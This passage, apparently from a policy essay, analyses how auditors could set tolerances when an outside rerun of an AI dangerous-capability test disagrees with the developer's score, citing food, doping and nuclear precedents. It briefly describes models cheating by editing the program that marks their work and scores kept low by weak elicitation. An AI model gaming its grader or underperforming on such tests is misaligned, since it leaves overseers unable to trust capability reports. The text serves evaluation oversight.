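The comparison is imperfect because an accountant who finds a misstatement can usually trace it to particular entries and give the right figure, while the auditor of an AI model has two noisy measurements and doesn't know whether either is wrong. The bulletin helps with deciding how much a known error matters, which comes after deciding whether a gap is an error at all.

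The bulletin also contains only half of the sliding rule. It objects to relying *exclusively* on percentages and gives reasons to take small errors seriously, but it doesn't say that a large error becomes acceptable when the company is far from a loss or from breaching a covenant. Someone who followed it would narrow the tolerance near the threshold and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

### Thresholds that are uncertain or not numerical

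Critics of a distance-based tolerance can object that nobody knows where the danger begins. If experts would place the threshold at 50% give or take 5 points, measuring a model's distance from 50% to the nearest point is false precision. Treating the 5 points as a standard uncertainty and combining them with the 3.5 points from sampling gives a total of about 6.1 points, which lowers the acceptance limit to about 39.9%. Adding tasks would then help very little, since even an unlimited number would raise the limit only to 41.8%.

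Unlike the statistical tolerance, the sliding tolerance also changes with the threshold. If the developer raised the threshold from 50% to 56%, the tolerance in Case A would grow from 4 points to 7, and the auditor would have to accept the same rerun that was suspicious before.

Defenders can answer that legal limits are rarely exact boundaries in nature. Water with 11 nanograms of mercury per litre isn't much more harmful than water with 9, but an inspector still needs to know whether a sample exceeds 10, because the law attaches consequences to that limit. Similarly, if a company has promised to add safeguards at 50%, its response depends on where the score falls relative to 50%, even if 45% would have been a wiser choice. I think this argument works for deciding when to investigate a gap between scores, but it is much weaker as an assurance that a model below the limit is safe.

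A harder objection is that many AI thresholds aren't numbers. The OIML guide covers only items with a single measurable quantity that has an essentially unique true value. A threshold such as "produces code that standard security products would probably miss" has no scale on which to subtract R from T.

Laboratories can make formal decisions without such a scale, as in UKAS's example of classifying a sample's smell. The laboratory may report a result only if it prepared the sample by a set method and kept it between 18 °C and 22 °C, and if the examiner was at least 99.5% reliable in a daily test of skill. These conditions apply to the examination because the smell itself has no margin of error in the usual sense. In a rerun of an expert assessment, the auditor could require both panels to see the same material and classify known examples correctly before anyone compares their conclusions.

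Distance from the threshold can still be judged roughly. If a threshold has four parts, a rerun that moves a model from meeting one part to meeting two is less urgent than a rerun that moves another model from three to four. An auditor could also ask how many experts would have to change their minds to alter the panel's conclusion. This approach is closer to the accounting bulletin, which lists circumstances for auditors to consider and gives no formula. But it doesn't let both sides work out the verdict in advance, which is the main attraction of a numerical tolerance.

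### Large gaps far from the threshold

The strongest objection to the sliding rule is that in Case B it accepts a gap that may come from a weak set-up, which the developer could use again on its next model. If a developer reports 5%, the tolerance would be 22.5 points, so a rerun could score more than five times as high without an inquiry.

Suppose the developer in Case B reports 35% for its next model, using the same set-up. If the shortfall stayed proportional, a proper test would give about 58%. The sliding tolerance at 35% would be 7.5 points, so a rerun would expose the problem. But if nobody reran that test, the auditor would have disregarded the only warning.

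Both precedents have separate provisions for bad practice, which apply whether or not a result is near a limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if EPA finds that a manufacturer's equipment or procedures don't correlate with its own, it accepts none of the manufacturer's test data for certification until the manufacturer has shown that the data are valid and the reasons for the mismatch are known. The SEC issued its accounting bulletin partly because some companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings, and the bulletin reminded companies of their legal duty to keep reasonably accurate books.

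The simplest fix is to use the smaller of the sliding and statistical tolerances. Case A would keep its tolerance of 4 points and Case B would get 7.8, so the auditor would investigate both. This loses the sliding rule's main attraction, which was that it saved the auditor from investigating large gaps far from the threshold. Distance could still determine what happens next. In Case A the developer might have to hold the release until someone explains the gap, while in Case B it could release the model and send its logs and prompts to the auditor within a month.

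## The case for counting only under-reporting

The statistical tolerance flags Case C, and so does the sliding tolerance if it applies in both directions. But the developer's reported score of 49% was more alarming than the rerun's 38%. A *one-sided criterion* flags a gap only when the rerun score is higher, as in Cases A and B, so it does not flag Case C.

Supporters of counting only under-reporting can argue from the consequences of the two kinds of error, from what a success or a failure on a test proves, or from what developers stand to gain. The arguments are independent, and they don't all lead to the same rule. No AI policy text seems to apply a one-sided criterion to reruns of dangerous-capability tests. The nearest precedents are a clause in the EU's code for AI developers and the rules for checking food labels.

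### The costs of the two errors

A false alarm is easier to correct than a false clearance. A company can lift an unnecessary safeguard a month later, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and nobody can undo an attack the model helped carry out. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, notes that the risks it covers may be irreversible and that a few people may be able to cause disproportionate harm.

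The costs can be turned into a rule for deciding when to treat the threshold as crossed. Let p be the probability that the model's true score is above the threshold. An auditor who treats the model as having crossed it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). An auditor who clears the model will be wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C(false clearance). Treating the threshold as crossed is the cheaper choice when

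$$p > \frac{C(\text{false alarm})}{C(\text{false alarm})+C(\text{false clearance})}$$

If the two errors cost the same, the auditor treats the threshold as crossed once that is more likely than not, and there is no guard band. As false clearance becomes more expensive, the auditor can accept less risk of it and the guard band widens. On the invented test, with 200 tasks and a threshold of 50%, the formula gives these limits:

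| Cost of false clearance relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable probability of being above the threshold | Guard band | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None | 50% |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | 5.8 points | 44.2% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 8.2 points | 41.8% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% | 10.9 points | 39.1% |

Anyone who asks for the conventional 95% confidence therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody has a reliable figure for this ratio, but the acceptance limit isn't very sensitive to it. Raising the ratio from 99 to 999 lowers the limit by less than 3 points. In Case A, almost any ratio gives the same answer. A rerun score of 49% leaves a 39% probability that the true score is above the threshold, so the auditor should treat the model as having crossed it if false clearance is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false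 alarm. If the auditor combines the two runs, the probability falls to about 3.5%, and the ratio would have to exceed 27 to justify the same decision.

These probabilities assume a *flat prior*, meaning that the auditor considered every true score equally likely before seeing the result. Suppose instead that the developer's previous model was weak, and the auditor expected a true score of about 35%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 39% in Case A then falls to about 2.5%. If the auditor had expected 55%, with the same standard deviation, it would rise to about 64%. So a developer and an auditor who agree on how bad each kind of error would be can still disagree on the verdict, and the developer has a reason to argue for the low expectation. A flat prior avoids that argument, but it ignores what both sides know about earlier models.

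The formula also gives each error a fixed severity, however far the model's true score is from the threshold. A model slightly above the threshold is probably about as dangerous as one slightly below it, but clearing a model with a true score of 80% could be far worse.

The difference in harm doesn't justify a completely one-sided rule either. A ratio of 99 to 1 means over-reporting deserves much less attention than under-reporting, and an auditor with a small budget might reasonably give it none. But a false alarm still does some harm, so if harm were the only consideration, the auditor should tolerate larger errors from over-reporting but still set a limit.

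### Scores as lower bounds

Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. This difference is a reason to count only under-reporting, regardless of whether under-reporting does more harm than over-reporting.

Suppose the model has a best achievable score c, and each team's elicitation falls short of it by an amount s, which can't be negative. With e for the error due to chance, the two scores are

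$$R = c - s_R + e_R, \qquad X = c - s_X + e_X$$

and the gap between them is

$$X - R = (s_R - s_X) + (e_X - e_R)$$

Suppose both tests are large enough to make the chance errors negligible. If the rerun scores 10 points higher, as in Case B, the developer's elicitation fell short by at least 10 points and the reported score is too low, because the outside team's shortfall can't be less than zero. If the rerun scores 11 points lower, as in Case C, the outside team fell short by at least 11 points, and the developer's elicitation may have been perfect. The auditor then learns that the rerun was weak, which is common when outsiders have a few days and the public version of a model, but learns nothing about under-reporting.

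The auditor should therefore compare the higher of the two scores with the threshold. In Case C the higher score is the developer's 49%, which lies inside every guard band in the table, so the model does not pass even though nobody questions the gap between the scores. Under the US car rules, the confirmatory result replaces the manufacturer's own. A regulator applying that rule here would use the rerun's 38% and clear the model based on the weaker test.

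In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues take a similar view of what evaluators should measure. They want developers to match the elicitation that likely misusers could achieve, and to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. They also want evaluation teams to have enough money and engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". If the aim is to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, a genuine higher score is better evidence than a lower one.

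Some high scores aren't genuine, though. The answers may have leaked into the model's training data, or the model may have found them online if the outside team gave it web access. The model may cheat, for instance by editing the program that marks its work. A language model used as a grader may be too lenient. Errors like these raise the score, and adding more tasks won't remove them. They have the same effect as a negative shortfall, so the argument from the equations no longer holds.

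Luck can also raise a score. If two honest runs, each on 200 fresh tasks, have the same true score near 50%, the higher result averages 2 points above the true score. The best of ten such runs averages more than 5 points above it. An auditor who always takes the highest score will therefore overstate what models can do, and by more with each rerun.

Auditors can check a suspicious success more easily than a suspicious failure. They can read the record of a successful attempt and see whether the model found the weakness itself or copied a published answer. In Case A, the outside party counted 14 more successes than the developer, so the gap would close if the auditor disqualified 14 of the outside party's successes and none of the developer's. The record of a failed attempt may reveal an obvious obstacle, such as a crashed tool, but no number of failures proves that a better attempt would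 have failed too.

### What the developer stands to gain

If a developer's model scores just below the threshold, scoring a few points higher could require months of work on safeguards before release. Good elicitation is also expensive, so the developer would be paying to find out that it can't release the model yet.

A developer can under-report a score without being dishonest. Engineers have a reason to look for a scoring bug when a model scores unexpectedly high on a hacking test, but they may take an unexpectedly low score as good news. If they find and fix more of the bugs that raise scores than of those that lower them, the published score will be too low, even though every correction was legitimate.

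Incentives also make Case C look innocent, because a company trying to hide a capability would hardly publish a score 1 point below the threshold and 11 points above what outsiders could reproduce. The incentive to under-report is weak in Case B, because with a threshold of 50% the company could release a model scoring 25% as easily as one scoring 15%. Someone who considered only incentives would therefore worry mainly about gaps near the threshold and would choose a rule close to the sliding tolerance. The lower-bound argument gives a better reason to investigate Case B because it applies at any distance from the threshold.

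The incentive can also reverse. A company that sells its model to security firms may want a high score on a hacking test, at least until the score reaches the threshold.

### Flagging a report or clearing it

A one-sided criterion still has to allow for chance, and the allowance can favour either side. In what might be called a *flagging test*, the auditor presumes that the report is sound and flags it only if the data show that the rerun's true score is higher. With a 5% error rate, the auditor flags the report when

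$$X - R > 1.645 \times SE(X-R)$$

The multiplier drops from 1.96 in the two-sided band to 1.645 because the whole 5% now lies in one direction. In Case A the limit is 8.2 points, so the auditor accepts the gap of 7. (The table of guard bands also contains 8.2, but only by coincidence.) Ignoring gaps in the other direction makes the test slightly more sensitive. If the developer's testing had understated the model's score by 7 points, the auditor would catch it about four times in ten, rather than three in ten under the two-sided rule.

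In a *clearing test*, the auditor presumes that the report is too low and clears it only if the data rule out a true gap larger than some margin m:

$$X - R + 1.645 \times SE(X-R) < m$$

This is a one-sided version of the reversed rule from wastewater testing. In Case A the left-hand side is 7 + 8.2 = 15.2, so the auditor can clear the report only if the margin is above 15.2 points.

| Case | Gap | Limit in the flagging test | Verdict in the flagging test | Margin needed in the clearing test |
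|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7 points | 8.2 points | Accept | Above 15.2 points |
| B | +10 points | 6.5 points | Flag | Above 16.5 points |
| C | −11 points | 8.1 points | Accept | None |

The choice between the tests decides who bears the uncertainty. Suppose the margin is 10 points, and both teams run 200 fresh tasks on a model that scores near 50%:

| Test | Honest reports that fail | Reports 10 points too low that pass |
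|---|---|---|
| Flagging | 5% | 36% |
| Clearing, with a 10-point margin | 36% | 5% |

The public bears the uncertainty under the flagging test, which lets through more than a third of seriously understated reports, while the clearing test shifts it to the developer by failing more than a third of honest ones. With about 540 tasks in each run, the two tests become the same rule, with a cut-off of 5 points and both error rates at 5%. The dispute over which test to use therefore arises because runs have too few tasks.

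The flagging test fits poorly with the argument from costs. Under the cost formula and a flat prior on the gap, waiting until under-reporting is 95% certain makes sense if a needless inquiry is 19 times as bad as a missed case of under-reporting. People who want a one-sided rule because missed dangers are so harmful presumably think a missed case is worse than a needless inquiry, so they should prefer the clearing test.

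Part of the answer is that the flagging test counts any true gap above zero as under-reporting, and missing a gap of half a point does almost no harm. Defenders of the test can also say that a flag may lead to an accusation of misreporting, which should require proof, and that a guard band already protects the public near the threshold. This reply is fair if the regulator has a guard band and applies it to the higher of the two scores. Otherwise, a model like the one in Case A could pass both checks on the developer's figure, since 42% is below the 44.2% acceptance limit.

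### Food labels

Food inspectors also compare a declared value with a new measurement, and they often know which kind of error harms the buyer. The FDA (2022), the US food regulator, sets numerical limits only for errors in the harmful direction. A food is legally misbranded if it contains over 20% more calories, sugars, fat, cholesterol or sodium than the label declares. For vitamins, minerals, protein and fibre, the buyer loses by getting too little, so a food must contain at least 80% of the declared amount if the nutrient occurs naturally and 100% if the manufacturer added it. The rule allows "reasonable" differences in the harmless direction without giving a figure.

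The FDA's test is a flagging test. The laboratory analyses a mixture of 12 packages, each from a different randomly chosen shipping case. The limit is 20% above the declared value, and the agency takes no action if the result exceeds it by less than the recognised variability of the method. Suppose a label declares 400 mg of sodium, which puts the limit at 480 mg. If the method generally varies by 5%, a result of 490 mg wouldn't lead to action, because it is only about 2% over the limit. The producer therefore gets two allowances, the 20% and the variability of the method. The regulation grants neither for added vitamins and other added nutrients, presumably because the manufacturer controls how much goes in.

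A 20% limit applied to AI scores would accept Case A, where the rerun is 17% above the reported score, and flag Case B, where it is 67% above. But with a reported score of 42%, it would also accept a rerun of up to 50.4%, which is over the threshold.

EU food guidance has a way to prevent this. The European Commission's *Guide a l'intention des autorites competentes pour le controle de la conformite* (2012), which has no legal force, gives inspectors ordinary tolerances that apply in both directions. If a food contains less than 10 g of sugar per 100 g, for example, the measured amount may be up to 2 g above or below the label. The tolerances can change when the label also carries a health or nutrition claim. A solid food may call itself low in sugars only if it contains at most 5 g per 100 g, and the range that inspectors accept then depends on how close the declared value is to 5 g:

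| Declared sugar per 100 g | Accepted measurements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g | About 0.5 g to 4.5 g | The ordinary range stays below the claim's limit |
| 4.1 g | 1 g to 5 g | The ordinary range would reach 6.1 g, so inspectors cut it off at 5 g |
| 5 g | About 1 g to 5 g, plus measurement uncertainty | The declared value is the claim's limit |

The 4.1 g row comes from the guidance, and the other two follow from its rules. Close to the claim's limit, inspectors tolerate very little error on the harmful side and more than usual on the harmless side, where they accept values up to 4 g below the limit. The system is one-sided only near the limit. Oddly, a label declaring exactly 5 g gets slightly more room at the top than one declaring 4.1 g, because inspectors allow for measurement uncertainty separately only for the 5 g label.

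The Finnish Food Authority's *Tolerances for nutrients* gives examples for minerals, where the harmful error is a content below the declared amount. A milk producer declares 120 mg of calcium per 100 ml and makes no claim about it, so inspectors accept a measurement as low as 77.7 mg. A juice producer labels a drink "contains potassium", which requires at least 150 mg per 100 ml, and declares exactly 150 mg. Inspectors measure 147 mg, and the drink passes only because adding the method's 4% uncertainty brings the result to about 153 mg. So even for claims, where the guidance is strictest, inspectors count the measurement uncertainty in the producer's favor.

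A developer's statement that its model is below the capability threshold is much like a claim on a food label, because the company's right to release the model depends on it. An auditor who copied the EU approach would use the limit from the flagging test but never accept a rerun at or above the threshold. If a developer reported 45%, the flagging test alone would allow a rerun of up to about 53%, but the auditor would accept only reruns below the 50% threshold. Case A, with a rerun of 49%, would still pass. To reject it, the auditor would have to set the cutoff at the bottom of a guard band instead of at the threshold.

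Under the European Commission's guidance, producers must also act in good faith. For nutrients that people try to avoid, such as sugar and salt, they shouldn't declare a value at the bottom of the tolerance range when their own average is higher. If a measurement falls outside the range, inspectors consider how large the gap is, whether the label overstated or understated the nutrient, how well the company's own checks work and whether it has had problems before. They then choose a response, from advice to a fine.

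The arguments about costs and incentives carry over from food to AI fairly well, but the lower-bound argument has no equivalent in food testing. If a competent laboratory finds little sugar in a biscuit, the biscuit probably contains little sugar, whereas a model may score low only because the evaluator used a poor prompt. AI auditors therefore have more reason than food inspectors to disregard a low rerun, but also more reason to distrust a low reported score.

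### The one-sided comparison in the EU code

Appendix 2.2 of the EU code contains a one-sided rule for AI scores, although it compares two models rather than two tests of the same model. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the appendix, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning one that was on the market before the code appeared or has had the full risk assessment. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially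 raise the risk.

In a talk called *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos illustrates the clause with a company that trains three related models at once. If the company can show that the largest is safe, it may not have to repeat all the work for the other two. The new model can score any amount lower than the reference, and only a higher score counts against it.

A company with a "similarly safe or safer" model doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety comparison can therefore determine whether there is any outside test to check the developer's score against.

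Weak elicitation matters here in a way that it doesn't when an outsider reruns a test, because the company produces the new model's scores itself. If it elicits that model's abilities poorly, the model looks safer than the reference. Weak elicitation of the reference model instead makes the condition harder to meet. A fair comparison requires testing both models equally well, and a one-sided limit on the scores doesn't ensure that.

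The code doesn't define a "negligible" margin, and possible readings differ widely. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as its reference model, and both score near 50% on ten unrelated benchmarks of 200 tasks each. With a margin of zero, the new model would meet the condition about 0.1% of the time, since it must not score higher on any of the ten. With a margin of 8.2 points on each benchmark, the allowance for chance in a flagging test, it would meet the condition about 60% of the time. But few people would call 8.2 points negligible, and a model that was truly 3 points better on every benchmark would still meet the condition about one time in five. Samwald and colleagues say that companies may disregard minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk, which favours a generous reading. They also ask for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error,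 which would make the developer bear the uncertainty, as in a clearing test.

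## The case for flagging over-reporting too

In Case C, the developer reported 49% and the outside team got 38%. The two-sided statistical tolerance flags this gap, but a one-sided criterion does not. Two honest runs would differ by this much, in either direction, only about one time in forty, so something other than luck probably explains the gap.

Supporters of a two-sided rule can accept that under-reporting is worse. They argue that an inflated score distorts later decisions about other models, and that large over-reporting often results from a fault that could hide a dangerous capability next time.

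### Inflated scores and later decisions

Under Appendix 2.2 of the EU code, a company can skip some checks on a new model that scores no higher than a reference model. Suppose the model in Case C becomes the reference, and its true score is 38% rather than the published 49%. The company then tests a new model with a true score of 45% on a single 200-task benchmark. The new model would score no higher than 38% about 3% of the time, but no higher than 49% almost nine times in ten. If the published score is used, the new model could therefore avoid outside evaluation despite having a true score 7 points higher than the reference model's.

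The comparison is useful only because the company has other evidence that the reference model is acceptable, such as a full risk assessment or a record on the market without incidents. That evidence concerns a model that solves 38% of the tasks, so it doesn't show that a model solving 45% is acceptable, even though 45% is below the 50% threshold. Inflation cancels out if it raises both models' scores equally. The problem arises when it affects only the reference, for example because some tasks had leaked into that model's training data and the company has since replaced them.

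If a reference model turns out not to qualify, Samwald and colleagues give the company six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. They also exempt a model from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. An inflated score for the downloadable model could make a stronger private model look exempt, even if the two came from different companies.

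Over-reporting can also distort forecasts. The code asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Suppose a developer reported 38% for last year's model, whose true score was 27%, and correctly reports 42% for this year's. A straight line through the reported scores rises by 4 points a year and reaches the threshold in two years. The true scores rose by 15 points, which puts the threshold a little over six months away. Companies reviewing their safety frameworks under the code have to consider how they expect their models to develop over the next 12 months, and the inflated score would push the predicted crossing beyond that period. Inflating the newest score instead would make the threshold look closer than it is.

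Developers also have commercial reasons to overstate what their models can do. Customers pay for skill at programming and reasoning, which also helps a model with hacking tasks. A developer planning a series of models would also benefit from a reference score that is as high as possible without triggering safeguards. The 49% in Case C raised little suspicion when hiding a capability was the only motive considered, but it is more suspicious if the company expects to compare its next three models with this one.

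### What a large gap can reveal

An auditor who investigates Case C may find several different faults, and the right response depends on which one it is.

| Finding | Which score to trust | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The outside team had a version that refuses hacking requests | 49% | Repeat the rerun with proper access |
| The outside team's tools crashed on some tasks | 49% | Fix the tools and repeat the rerun |
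| The developer's grader accepted wrong answers | 38%, if the rerun was sound | Correct the published score |
| The teams tested different versions of the model | Each score, for its own version | Establish which version the company will release |

A weak rerun is the most important of these to discover. If the outside team's set-up lowers scores by 11 points, it will hide an 11-point understatement by the next developer. Under a one-sided criterion, nobody looks into a low rerun, so the outside team could keep using a test that misses the understatements it is meant to detect.

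The wording of the EU code (Samwald and colleagues) also gives some support for flagging differences in either direction. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible, defined as getting "consistent" results from the same data, code and conditions. A rerun 11 points below the original is no more consistent with it than one 11 points above. Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the EU's AI Office asks. Five samples are unlikely to explain a difference of 22 tasks, but a larger set might show whether the developer's successes were genuine.

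### The higher of two valid scores

Until someone explains the gap, the auditor still needs a score to compare with the threshold. If the auditor used the lower score, which in Case C is the rerun's 38%, a developer could avoid safeguards by giving outsiders too little time or a restricted version of the model.

The lower-bound argument supports using the higher score if that score is valid, meaning that the team tested the right version, the tools and marking worked, and the successes were genuine. This rule is inferred from that argument and from the code's instruction to minimise under-elicitation, not quoted from a regulation. Under this rule, a lower rerun alone never releases a developer from safeguards. For example, the safeguards stay if a developer reports 52% and an outside team gets 41%.

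The developer can still challenge its own high score, but it needs evidence about particular tasks. In Case C, the model solved 98 tasks and the acceptance limit is 88, so the developer would have to show that at least 10 of the successes weren't genuine, for instance because the model found the answers online. If the auditor removed the disputed tasks from the test instead of counting them as failures, the total would shrink too, and the developer would have to discredit 19.

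Taking the higher score makes the result more sensitive to luck, since a model now has to pass twice. A regulator can allow for this by raising the acceptance limit. With two independent runs of 200 tasks, the effect is as follows:

| Rule | Model with a true score of 50% passes | Model with a true score of 40% fails |
|---|---|---|
| One run, limit of 44.2% | 5% | 11% |
| Higher of two runs, limit of 44.2% | 0.3% | 21% |
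| Higher of two runs, limit of 47.3% | 5% | 4% |

A limit of 47.3% protects the public as well as a single run does, and fewer developers add safeguards they didn't need. The 49% in Case C fails under either limit. But the higher limit is safe only if both teams test equally well. If the rerun is so weak that it always scores lower, the result depends only on the developer's run, and a model exactly at the threshold would pass about 22% of the time. So an auditor who wants to use the higher limit has to investigate low reruns first.

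### Protection from a false accusation

A finding of under-reporting suggests that a company misled a regulator about a danger. Chance alone can produce such a finding, and each additional rerun makes that more likely.

Recording gaps in both directions helps an honest developer defend itself. If an outside team reruns ten independent tests and scores higher on five and lower on five, the gaps look like noise. If it scores higher on nine or ten, chance is a poor explanation, even if no single gap was large enough to flag, because chance would produce such a result only about 1% of the time. An auditor who recorded only the higher reruns would find it harder to tell these two cases apart. With 200 tasks per run and scores near 50%, those records would show an average shortfall of about 4 points for a developer whose errors average zero. Samwald and colleagues want safety margins to reflect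 the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a one-sided record would also make the margins wrong.

Anti-doping authorities explicitly allow for measurement error in the athlete's favour. Some substances count against an athlete only above a threshold. For these, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets a *decision limit*, which is the threshold plus the measurement uncertainty, and a result between the two does not count as a violation. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) discusses the use of uncertainty in setting these limits. WADA had also rounded the limits up, which favours the athlete, according to a footnote in its 2019 rules that Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* describes.

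WADA also uses decision limits for a composite score, which is closer to an AI test than a simple concentration is. Böhning, Liu and colleagues (2016) describe the GH-2000 score, which combines two biological markers and adjusts for age to detect misuse of growth hormone. However, under *Article R232-43 of the French Sports Code*, as translated by French Business Law, any quantity of a prohibited substance is a violation unless WADA has specified a decision limit for it.

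On the invented test, a limit set WADA's way would be 55.8%, the score needed for guarded rejection. It allows for the same uncertainty as the acceptance limit of 44.2% but guards against the opposite error. A wrongful ban can end an athlete's career, while missing someone slightly over the threshold does limited harm to the other competitors. With a dangerous AI model, false clearance is the more harmful error.

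A developer accused of misreporting is in much the same position as the athlete and deserves similar protection. That protection needn't delay safeguards, because a guard band can trigger them without anyone accusing the developer.

### Two bands with different consequences

These arguments suggest a compromise that lets a rerun fall further below the developer's score than it may rise above it. If the rerun is above the allowed range, the developer has to add safeguards or submit to a retest. If it is below the range, the developer and the outside team have to explain the gap, and the higher valid score applies until they do.

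One version would flag 10% of honest reports for under-reporting and 2.5% for over-reporting. The upper limit is then 1.28 standard errors of the gap, and the lower limit is 1.96.

| Case | Gap | Accepted range | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7 points | −9.7 to +6.4 points | Safeguards or a retest |
| B | +10 points | −7.8 to +5.1 points | Safeguards or a retest |
| C | −11 points | −9.7 to +6.3 points | Explanation |

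In Case B a retest makes more sense than safeguards, since both scores are far below the threshold. The verdict on Case C depends on the chosen error rates. If the auditor flagged only 1% of honest reports for over-reporting, the lower limit would move to −11.5 points and Case C would pass.

Flagging one honest report in ten is acceptable because a flag leads only to a retest or to temporary safeguards, and the auditor can require stronger evidence before alleging misconduct. If both sides run the test again on fresh tasks, an honest developer will exceed the upper limit twice in a row only about 1% of the time.

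The most serious objection to the lower band is that it could discourage good elicitation. A developer that spends months finding the best prompts will often beat an outside team that has a week. If it has to answer questions each time, it may try less hard. Keeping the consequence mild reduces this risk. A developer whose successes are genuine should also be able to explain the gap easily by showing the auditor the records of those runs.

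### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear plants check their safety instruments in a similar way. When pressure, for example, reaches a set value called the *setpoint*, an instrument triggers a protective action such as shutting down the reactor. Technicians periodically measure the value at which the instrument would trigger and compare it with the instrument's last setting.

Technicians checking a plant's instruments can use two limits. The *allowable value* is one-sided and marks the least cautious setpoint that still protects the plant. The *as-found tolerance* is the most the setpoint should have moved in either direction since the previous check. Suppose technicians set an instrument to act at 100 units, with an allowable value of 106 and a tolerance of 3 units. If they later find its setpoint at 95, it would act early, which is safe. But the setpoint has moved further than a working instrument's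 should, and next time it may move the other way.

*Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues for checking both directions because a large change in the safe direction may indicate faulty equipment or a faulty analysis. The allowable value alone is inadequate because it ignores such changes, so the guide also calls for a tolerance that contains 95% of the changes expected from a working instrument. It says the cautious choice is to overestimate uncertainty when setting a safety margin but to underestimate it when looking for malfunctions, because too wide a tolerance would conceal them. An AI auditor unsure of a test's standard error could likewise use a high estimate for the guard band and a low one for the discrepancy tolerance.

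The 2014 draft never received final approval, but the NRC's final guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), keeps the two-sided check. It makes the as-found tolerance, rather than the allowable value, the test of whether an instrument is working. If a result falls outside the tolerance, the plant must evaluate the instrument immediately, before returning it to service.

The TSTF, a nuclear-industry task force, proposed different consequences for the two limits. It called the proposal a compromise because the industry didn't share the regulator's concern. If the setpoint is past the allowable value, the plant declares the instrument inoperable and takes the required action. If the setpoint is outside the two-sided tolerance but still on the safe side of the allowable value, technicians may return the instrument to service after confirming that it works and resetting it.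 They also log the result for further evaluation. If they can't confirm that the instrument works, they declare it inoperable.

The TSTF also explains how extra caution can hide a fault. When a plant sets an instrument well on the safe side, the setpoint can move a long way without passing the allowable value, and operators may conclude that nothing is wrong. Similarly, the reported score in Case B was so far below the threshold that the model looked safe even with a 10-point error.

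Applied to reruns, the nuclear rules support checking both directions and matching the response to the danger. They offer less support for a wider band on the safe side. The 2014 draft allows separate limits for each direction, but it bases both on how far a working instrument is expected to move, and it says a single figure is more common. AI also has no equivalent of resetting the instrument, which lets technicians restore the plant's protection before they have found the cause.

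The same reasoning could still produce unequal bands for AI, because honest reruns may not be centred on the reported score. If outside teams usually score 3 points lower because they have less time, 95% of honest gaps in Cases A and C would fall between about −12.7 and +6.7 points. An auditor using that band would flag Case A and accept Case C. But a band based on outside teams' usual performance would also treat weak reruns as normal. To justify the 3-point allowance, the auditor would need trials in which both teams tested the same older model with full access. The allowance would then cover ordinary differences in time and skill, but not a failed rerun.

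## What produces the gaps seen in practice

The right width for these bands depends on whether scores usually differ because of chance, set-up or misreporting. The evidence so far suggests that set-up causes most of the large gaps. Chance usually moves the score on a test of several hundred tasks by a few points, while changes in set-up have moved scores by 20 points or more. No published case appears to show a developer deliberately under-reporting a dangerous-capability score. But most of the evidence comes from tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning, where developers want high scores, so it is a weaker guide to what they do when a high score is unwelcome.

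### The same agent, run again

Many tests now use *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. A *harness* is the program around the model that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 programming tasks, using two harnesses and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times.

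The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting randomness to zero didn't make the runs agree. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences then led to different approaches to the problem.

The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, depending on the configuration. This implies a 95% band of about 2 to 5 points for the gap between two single runs on the same 500 tasks. For 200 tasks, the band would be about 3 to 8 points. The top of that range matches the 8.0 points in Miller's illustration, where both runs use the same tasks and attempt each task once. If both teams in Case A had used the same tasks, chance alone would be a poor explanation for their 7-point gap in the steadier configurations.

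Results on individual tasks can vary a lot between runs even when the overall score is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one configuration, with an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet 16 of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user passed in some runs and failed in others. An auditor who compares two teams' results task by task should therefore expect many disagreements even when the overall scores are close.

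When a test has only a few long tasks, a change in one task's result moves the total score more. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. On a test of 20 such tasks, that one change would move the total by 3.5 points.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each on a single task. Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored the finished program on flights that no agent had seen. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107 on the accuracy scale, more than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. When the researchers compared two pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out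 ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

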